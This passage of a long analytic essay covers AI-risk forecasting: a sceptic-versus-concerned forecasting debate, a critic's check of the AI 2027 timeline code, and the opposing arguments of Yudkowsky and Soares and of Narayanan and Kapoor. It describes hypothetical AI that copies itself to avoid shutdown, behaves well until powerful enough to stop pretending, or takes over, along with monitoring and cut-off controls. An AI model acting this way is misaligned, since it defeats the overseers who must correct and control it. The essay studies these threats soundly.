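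Scott Alexander, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction and didn't have enough time to absorb them. One sceptical participant complained that most of the worried people had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

These accounts come from a handful of people who chose to comment, and one of them told a participant who had dropped out early that the best discussions came later. Shallow debate would also explain only why few people changed their minds, not why the groups disagreed at the start.

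One possible explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, even if it is a poor guide. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. One critic suggested that this list kept the experts close to 5%, while the superforecasters were better at resisting it. A participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% had the opposite worry, that others had taken the 10% estimate, from the philosopher Toby Ord, as the most alarming view a sensible person could hold and hadn't wanted to go above it.

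Organisers would do better to hold such a list back until everyone has made a first forecast. But both groups had the same material, so anchoring explains the gap only if they reacted to it differently, which nobody tested. If the list pulled everyone towards 5%, the superforecasters would have given even lower figures without it.

The groups also started from different assumptions. McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the latest round of hype in a field that had disappointed people for decades. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, so some of the disagreement may be about how fragile civilisation is, although the gap was widest for AI. Recruitment may also have contributed, since 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has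 long treated AI as a leading threat.

The organisers have suggested a less flattering explanation, that the people most worried about AI may look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when no result will arrive soon enough to embarrass them. This could explain why they gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and why they overestimated how worried others would be. But someone who honestly believes that dangerous AI is coming, though not soon, would also give extreme forecasts only for the distant future.

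### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute designed the second debate, held in April and May 2023, partly to find out whether the two sides would disagree less if they engaged with each other better. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The organisers chose eleven sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. Nine of them were superforecasters. For the concerned group, the organisers looked for people likely to put the risk above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The eleven people they chose were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Several also had strong forecasting records on short-range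 questions.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's position.

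The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world's population below a million or its annual output below a trillion dollars. This is much narrower than Carlsmith's definition because it excludes a permanent AI takeover in which billions of people stay alive in a working economy. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after deciding that such a takeover was more likely than they had thought.

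| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this slight convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave the response of governments and the public to AI risk as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and they had seen more talk of regulation than they expected. Only one of the six cited something that might have come from the discussion, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. (A sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error.)

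The sceptics often argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, so the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic put the probability at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%. Those figures are closer together, but the groups clearly disagreed about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

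### Whether each side understood the other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong and distrusted arguments without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned group was impressed by the speed of progress and thought competition would make developers reckless.

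A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account left out at least one of the concerned group's arguments. Some of that group's case rested on the argument that survival, too, requires many things to go right, much as Soares had argued against Carlsmith. Perhaps few people had made this argument, since Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a remark from only one participant, but it directly answers one of the sceptics' main points.

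Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists themselves. A harder test would be to mix genuine arguments with the other side's imitations and see whether anyone could tell them apart. The researchers acknowledge that repeating an argument isn't the same as appreciating its force, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Still, the comparison is decent evidence that the disagreement didn't come from simple ignorance of the other side's case.

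### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, looking mainly for events that would either happen or not by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of them into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and asked four questions that took about an hour. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

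The organisers then calculated a "value of information", which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. Their example is a forecaster called Alice, who puts catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by how likely they are, these two later forecasts have to average out to her present one:

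0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

If they averaged 25%, she would already expect to become more worried, and ought to raise her forecast now.

The value of information is the average size of the two changes, weighted in the same way. For a change from a present forecast p to a later forecast q, the size is:

D = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities than a simple comparison of percentage points would. Alice's question scores 0.0045. To make that number easier to interpret, Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the score for a perfect question, whose answer would make her certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question scores about 2% as much, which is typical of the better cruxes for the concerned group.

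### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

A second score measures how much less two people can expect to disagree once they know the answer to a question. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both think it 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. They differ only about the chance of that growth, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Whether the growth happens is almost a perfect crux, because they will nearly agree about extinction by 2030 either way.

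The participants found nothing close to this. Their best crux was whether METR or a similar testing group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can find ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the real world. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 could expect this question to reduce their disagreement more than any other. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the figures for the median pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

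| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, the method that Adamczewski considered for combining survey answers, gives about 22%. The expected gap is then:

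0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7

That is one point less than the present gap of 22.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give a reduction of 1.2 points because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it shrinks by 5.35%, and then apply that percentage to the 22.7 points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

If testers found these abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more, so their views would end up further apart. They can expect to get closer only because testers more likely won't find them, which would make Yael a little less worried and move her closer to Blake.

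The sceptics' low forecasts also limit how much they can expect the answer to any question to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because their possible later forecasts have to average 0.1%, just as Alice's two had to average 20%.

Alarming evidence could still change sceptics' minds. The median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, but would raise their forecast tenfold, to 1%, if it came. The expected change is small largely because sceptics don't expect to see the evidence. People might change their minds much more if several of these events happened together, but Rosenberg and colleagues asked about only one event at a time.

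The answers were also unstable. The organisers asked the METR question in a quick version and a slow one, with nearly the same wording. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 40% chance in the quick version and 25% in the slow one. The organisers also asked, in both versions, about two separate incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The median concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe if these happened was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the slow one, so even the direction of the change reversed.

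Forecasters may also have imagined different events. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked what avoiding deactivation meant. It might only require copies of a system that restart one another, or it might require breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder. A sceptic who pictured the first and a concerned forecaster who pictured the second would give very different answers even if they agreed about AI.

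### Disagreements about trust and timing

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their own estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic's estimate would stay the same. The sceptics' median would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster's estimate of the risk of AI extinction rose to 5% or more.

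This may be reasonable rather than just loyalty to one's own side. If someone whose judgment you trust changes their mind, they have probably learned something, and Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than loyalty. It still makes agreement harder, because each group is waiting for a signal from people the other group doesn't especially trust.

Some popular topics were poor cruxes. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, compared with 2% for the sceptics. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took rapid growth as a sign that AI was dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Cotra defined transformative AI by this kind of growth,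 so two people could agree with her forecast of when it would arrive and still disagree about whether to fear it.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform human minds in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances that at least one of several bad outcomes would occur within a thousand years, but expected them at very different times:

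| When at least one bad outcome from AI occurs | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected a long delay because the last few per cent of tasks might include many important ones that still need people, as with self-driving cars. They also thought that robots might improve much more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

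The groups disagree about more than timing. The bad outcomes they considered ranged from extinction to a steep fall in human wellbeing. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, of a steep fall in wellbeing because people misuse AI. Forecasters can therefore give similar total probabilities for bad outcomes while worrying about quite different ones.

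### What the failure to agree says about care

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs can't keep disagreeing once they all know one another's conclusions. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that real people rarely start with identical beliefs, and these participants didn't. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Two months of discussion couldn't show which was the better guide to AI.

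Opponents also often work together without reaching agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had tried it. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars can often run a new study together to test their disagreement, whereas Blake and Yael had to wait until 2030 to test theirs.

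One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the result was strong evidence against the concerned group's view. The reader argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so one that can't raise the forecasts of clever people with good records even to 1% or 2% is probably not good enough. The reader added that superforecasters lose little by changing their minds, whereas people who work on AI safety may enjoy believing that their work is extremely important. Another reader replied that worried people need long arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, while sceptics can point to the past. This reply explains why the arguments are long but doesn't make them more reliable.

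The first reader's challenge is serious, but the way the organisers chose participants weakens it. The sceptics had already debated AI in the tournament, and the organisers picked them because their forecasts were low, so they were unusually likely to be people whom the standard arguments don't persuade. The concerned group had probably heard most of the sceptics' objections before, too. We would expect small changes from two such groups, whichever group is right.

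Neither group seems to have been careless. They worked for weeks, could mostly explain what their opponents thought, and made forecasts that others can check in 2030. Yet 0.12% and 20% can hardly both be good estimates of the same risk, so at least one careful group was probably far off. Repeated criticism can expose a forecaster who ignores objections, but in this case it couldn't show which forecast to believe.

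The questions that resolve in 2030 may not settle it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Even if one side does much better on the 2030 questions, the institute leaves open how much that should increase trust in that side's forecast for 2100.

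## How an outside critic checked the AI 2027 timeline model

The forecasters in those two debates mostly exchanged judgments, which nobody could rerun. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, came with computer code, so an outsider could test part of it line by line.

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027 and automates the whole economy within another year or two. It has two endings, and the AI kills everyone in one of them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, produced it with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, and Scott Alexander wrote the prose. Lifland explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

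The story describes one possible future, and a separate timeline model supports its date. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out the model in *Timelines Forecast*, with help from the forecasting company FutureSearch. They forecast when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 of these AI agents for every human research engineer it employs, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

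In the story, this happens in March 2027. The team had settled on 2027 early in the writing, when it was Kokotajlo's median for AGI. By publication, his median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, though both still considered 2027 the most likely year. Both medians are far earlier than 2042, the year by which the typical surveyed researcher expects an even chance that machines can do every task. A superhuman coder is much narrower than that, but the team expects it to speed up AI research so much that the other abilities follow quickly.

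### From fifteen minutes to ten years

The timeline model starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 80% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading AI system in early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

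The simpler of the model's two methods calculates how long that horizon will take to grow to the length a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic estimated that length at about a month and a half of work. Lifland estimated ten years of work, to allow for METR's tasks being tidier than real ones. Both put the horizon's current doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's seven-month average since 2019 and the 3.5-month pace since 2024.

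Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. (Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.) Ten years of work is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes, which takes log₂(80,000) = 16.3 doublings. The two main cases then give:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10% less time |
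|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |

Counted from March 2025, Lifland's figures give 2031 or 2028. The simulation adds about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems in-house than they have released. It then shortens the wait to account for AI helping with AI research along the way. Across thousands of runs with randomly varied inputs, Lifland's median was August 2027.

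The authors preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds time for each ability that the benchmark doesn't test. Lifland allowed three months for handling large codebases, six for working without ready-made feedback and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. FutureSearch's forecasters allowed 11, 18 and 15 months for the same three gaps. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* shows that this method gave Lifland a median of 2028 and FutureSearch a median of 2032.

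*Comments on AI 2027* objects that lists of gaps have a poor record, because people keep discovering new gaps after AI closes the old ones. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. That may be true, but given this history, allowing 5.5 months for everything unforeseen looks rather optimistic.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The best-known critique is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), which a pseudonymous computational physicist published in June 2025. He examined only the timeline model and had Lifland look over the draft for factual errors. He mainly criticized the accelerating curve.

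If the first doubling takes time T, and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take:

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹ = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.9, the term rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total can never exceed T / (1 − r). For a first doubling of 4.5 months, that is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028. Solving for the horizon H after t months gives:

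H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

When titotal used his version of this formula for 2030, he got a negative number with an imaginary part.

The curve can still be a good approximation over a limited range, and the simulation stops at the horizon a superhuman coder needs, long before infinity. A Reddit user ran a more revealing test by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. Starting so low adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant pace but delay Lifland's ten-year horizon by only eight months on the accelerating curve.

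AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also slow down the first doubling. The authors expect doublings to get easier as AI becomes able to do longer tasks, so a much weaker system should improve much more slowly. By that rule, a 15-nanosecond system would need 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The authors are right, so the nanosecond test doesn't refute the curve.

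It does show how much depends on the 10%, a figure that the original model fixed without giving a source or a range. Here is how long Lifland's ten-year horizon takes with other values, again leaving out any help from AI:

| Time saved on each doubling | Months to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 37 |
| 15% | 28 |

The original arguments for acceleration were weak. One was that METR's recent results had improved faster, but there were few of them. Another was that companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, this weakens the case for acceleration, because shrinking delays make progress look faster than it is, and the authors withdrew the argument.

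They also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one day to two, since long projects draw on the same skills of planning and noticing mistakes. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. (He also overstated the claim, saying that the later step would have to be 60% easier. Taking 10% off each of the four or five doublings in between makes it about 40% easier.)

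In their reply, the authors relied more on another argument. By METR's definition, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible, growth must eventually accelerate. This is a good argument for acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show whether acceleration starts when the horizon is an hour or a year.

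Lifland tried to estimate that too. He judged how much harder some increases in task length are than others, without checking what his answers would imply for the curve. They implied a saving of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30% between weeks and years. By his own estimates, the curve speeds up too early. The team still thinks it should have given acceleration more than 45%, and it kept the simple curve for its next model, with a saving of 8%.

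METR's 11 data points don't determine which growth curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, and the two matched almost equally well, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. Their dates for superhuman coders range from less than a year away to never. The AI 2027 team said they liked this part of his critique and agreed with it.

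### Running the model backwards

A forecaster can also test a growth model by backcasting, which means running it into the past, where the answers are known. titotal did this for the part of the AI 2027 model that estimates how much AI speeds up AI research.

That part uses a multiplier for research speed, where 1 means no help from AI and 2 means research goes twice as fast. In the model, the multiplier is about 1.1 in 2025 and, for Lifland, 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. When titotal ran the model back to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down.

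He concluded that the equation was unjustified. The authors eventually found that it wasn't the one Lifland had intended. He had meant the extra help, the part above 1, to grow by a steady percentage, but the code applied that growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two versions give:

intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The code therefore had AI speeding up research much too early. Fixing this one mistake makes Lifland's median nine months later. A reader could easily have missed it, since both formulas look sensible and give the same values at the start and the end.

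After the correction, the accelerating curve also matches METR's past measurements much better, while the constant-doubling curve matches the earliest ones worse. The forecasters attribute the better match largely to luck, because they hadn't run this test before publishing.

### Where the description and the code differed

The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and concludes that AI will match the best human score in 2026. titotal searched the code and found that the simulation never uses this curve. Each forecaster had instead entered their own range of dates, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland told him that the curve had "informed" these judgments.

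titotal at first called this a falsehood because he thought the write-up left out the ranges. They were in a table he had overlooked, and he withdrew the word, though he still thought most readers would be misled. He also fitted an S-curve of his own without choosing its ceiling in advance, and it implied that AI scores had already almost peaked. The authors rightly rejected that fit, since known solutions to the tasks score far higher. Both sides' attempts show that the scores alone couldn't locate the ceiling, so somebody had to guess.

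A graph that the authors shared widely was more misleading. It showed time horizons rising along a curve towards 2027, and according to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier. The model used 10%, and the curve didn't come from the model. Lifland had planned to replace it with one from a real run but ran out of time. The authors later discovered that, because of another bug, the curve didn't match the caption either.

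Kokotajlo and Alexander had meanwhile cited new METR results near this curve as support for their forecast, though Kokotajlo called it "way too early" to tell. The authors apologised for the bug, but added that a typical run of the real model gave lower horizons for 2025, so the same results would have looked like even stronger evidence for short timelines. That is a fair point about speed, but the curve did not come from the model, so results near it do not test the model.

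### What moved the dates

Lifland had already made a larger correction before titotal published. It came mostly from suggestions by another critic, Peter Johnson, and the AI Futures Project paid each of them $500. These are Lifland's medians from the simpler method:

| Version | Median | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | – |
| May 2025 | February 2029 | Johnson's suggestions |
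| With the bug fixed, December 2025 | November 2029 | titotal's backcast |

The largest of the May changes moved the median by 13 months. It allowed for diminishing returns, meaning each improvement in AI software takes more research than the last. Together, the May changes moved the median by 27 months and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. None of them came from new measurements of AI. In their first reply to titotal, Kokotajlo and Lifland had written that his criticisms weren't strong enough to move their overall median significantly, though Lifland later added a note that they might.

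At the end of December 2025 the team replaced the whole model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts that coding will be fully automated three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point. titotal and Johnson had both found problems in the same part of the old model. The team says titotal's feedback influenced its later work indirectly, but nobody has worked out how much of the change in the forecast is due to criticism.

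New data moved the forecast dates later, then earlier. By December 2025, Lifland had lengthened his estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. According to AI Productivity (2026), a website about AI tools, the team's update for the first quarter of 2026 then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One of the three reasons for these earlier dates was a newer version of METR's measurements.

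Both men were therefore back at roughly the years they had given in April 2025, but for a different milestone, the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Unlike the earlier milestone, this doesn't require agents 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, so the same year is probably a slightly slower forecast than before.

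Even careful readers disagree about why these dates moved. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at publication. If so, later events can't explain a move from 2027 to 2028, as Zvi claims they do in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complain of substantial errors in news reports about the new model. Some could come from comparing Kokotajlo's 2028 from April 2025 with Lifland's early 2032 from December, which gives a delay of about four years that neither of them made.

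### A procedure for checking claims

A checker with limited time should start with the claims the conclusion depends on. In *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, Davies instead checked the scenario's citations and reported that many of the cited works don't contain evidence for its predictions. If he is right, that is poor scholarship, but a commenter thought titotal's criticisms were much more serious. The commenter has a point, because the conclusion may not depend on a badly cited claim, whereas changing the 10% figure moves the predicted date by years.

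Changing one input at a time is a quick way to find the claims that matter, but it can miss some of them when two parts of a model have similar effects. *The practical value of flawed models* describes distrusting the accelerating curve and setting its probability to almost zero, yet missing many of the problems titotal found. Time horizons still accelerate in the simulation without that curve, because AI still speeds up research. Lifland found that his updated model still gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 after he removed the curve. A checker should therefore also try switching off both sources of acceleration together.

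The next step is to trace each important number to its source. The 15-minute horizon comes directly from METR, the 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between two of METR's trends, and the 10% is a guess. A genuine source can still be used to argue in the wrong direction, as happened with release delays. The weak number in Cotra's biological anchors model was based on a published study, so the checker also has to ask whether the source measured the right thing.

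Rerunning the code then shows whether it matches its description. Absurd inputs and past dates are worth testing alongside reasonable ones because they expose behaviour that doesn't appear near the central estimate. The critic's work needs the same checks. titotal published his own code and warned readers to expect errors, which made his mistakes easier to find.

Finally, the checker should note which way each error pushed the result. Most of the known errors in this model made its forecast for superhuman coders too early. They include the research bug, the missing diminishing returns and a mistake the authors later found in Lifland's estimate for cost and speed. He had allowed about seven months, but better reasoning from the same data would have given between eight months and nearly two years. At least one inconsistency made the forecast too late. Lifland's estimate of three months for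 large codebases assumed that horizons would be doubling every three months by then, but titotal calculated that they would be doubling every 1.2 months in the accelerating case, which makes the gap shorter.

One-sided errors can mean that the authors checked results they disliked more carefully than results they expected, or that the critics looked for errors in only one direction. Johnson and titotal found reasons for later dates, and nobody seems to have searched as hard for mistakes that made the forecast too late. The pattern is a good reason to move the forecast somewhat later than the known corrections require, but it isn't evidence of bad faith.

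This check was possible only because the authors had published their inputs and code. They aim for what they call reasoning transparency, which means letting readers see where each estimate comes from and how much confidence it deserves. They did well at showing where the estimates came from, but less well at showing how much confidence they deserved. titotal complained that the graphs and research supplements made guesses look like extrapolations from data, and in December 2025 the authors added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The notice should have been there from the start, ideally with a label on each guessed number.

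The two sides still disagree about how people should use such a model. titotal thinks nobody should base life decisions on it, and recommends plans that hold up however AI develops. Lifland replies that people can't avoid making some assumption. Someone who ignores the question when deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, is assuming that AGI is far away. He is right, but this only shows that people need an estimate, which could come from another source. Gregory Lewis, commenting on titotal's critique, suggested consulting a wide range of models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving this one very little weight.

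## Two dissenting forecasts that point in opposite directions

Critics could test the AI 2027 timeline by running its code. Two other forecasts from 2025 are argued in prose and have no code to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and stay under human control.

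### The case that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional forecast. *AI Ethics*, a commentary from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, quotes their thesis about a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any person at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict when anyone will build one. In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, points out that their argument doesn't apply if progress stops before anyone does.

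Engineers shape a modern AI system's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until the system scores well in training, rather than writing the behaviour by hand. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system is trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that training won't produce the goals developers wanted. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food. People later invented sweeteners with no calories. A system trained to be helpful could likewise end up wanting something that only looked like helpfulness during training.

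They then argue that keeping people alive is hardly ever the best way to achieve such a goal. Humans use land and energy that a machine could use for other things, and might build a rival machine, but a superintelligence would win a conflict with them.

Finally, they explain why they don't expect developers to learn from their mistakes. Adler notes that they don't think alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) is impossible, and with enough attempts, engineers might get it right. But a system capable of killing everyone has to be safe the first time, and engineers can practise only on weaker systems, which may behave differently.

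### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't predicting that AI will matter little. They separate inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Each step takes time, and the last can take decades. Electric power, for example, made factories more productive only after a long delay, when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

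Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 cases of organisations using software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis shows why caution is sensible. It did well in its maker's tests, partly because it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. When hospitals used it, it missed two-thirds of cases.

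They also reject the idea of AI as a mind that far surpasses human minds. In their view, the power to change the world matters most, and people have always gained it by using tools. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use it. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

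Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI even if alignment is imperfect. Organisations can audit and monitor AI systems, limit their access to what a task requires, install automatic cut-offs, and try them on minor jobs first. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before giving it control of a factory. A system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that AI can help detect. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in a forecast about whether people will keep control.

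### How far each is from the experts

The 10% median in the latest AI Impacts survey is a poor comparison for Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, because it includes the possibility that nobody builds dangerous AI. Estimates that assume advanced AI arrives are a closer match. Their book's title doesn't include a percentage, so the table uses 95% to represent near certainty.

| Group | Chance of disaster if advanced AI arrives | How many times higher the odds are at 95% |
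|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | about 1,900 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% | about 360 |
| Concerned group in the 2023 debate | about 22% | about 67 |

(The 22% is the concerned group's final forecast of 20%, divided by the 90% chance they gave to AI outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.)

These groups answered different questions, so their figures can only be compared roughly. The researchers, for instance, were considering HLMI, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. The median researcher gave a 60% chance of machines vastly better than people within thirty years of HLMI. Even if every extremely bad outcome came from those machines, the risk given such machines would be only 5% / 60%, or about 8%. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore dissent from all three groups, including the one that the organisers chose because its members were worried.

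Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to place because they give no probabilities. They do give a rough date in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a statement they wrote with three of the AI 2027 authors. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, or until about 2075. That is more than thirty years after the 2042 date that AI researchers gave for machines doing every task, but more than twenty years before the 2098 date they gave for the automation of every job. Whether the pair dissent on timing therefore depends on which of those two dates their forecast is compared with.

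They disagree with the researchers about whether it is useful to put a number on the probability of catastrophe. Their priorities are more typical, in that they worry less about extinction than about inequality, job losses and the erosion of democracy. Only 3% of the AI researchers in one large survey named existential risk as their main concern.

### Why neither argument splits easily

Yudkowsky distrusts forecasts that multiply the probabilities of many stages together, and he criticizes this method as the multiple-stage fallacy. In the book, he and Soares separate hard predictions from easy ones. For example, someone playing against a leading chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is a similarly easy prediction because many different paths lead to it.

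Even an easy prediction has parts. Theirs needs a superintelligence whose goals differ from what its makers intended, a conflict between those goals and human survival, a victory for the machine, and no second chance for people. For the total to reach 95%, each of these four would need a probability of about 98.7%, assuming the earlier ones are true:

0.95^(1/4) = 0.987

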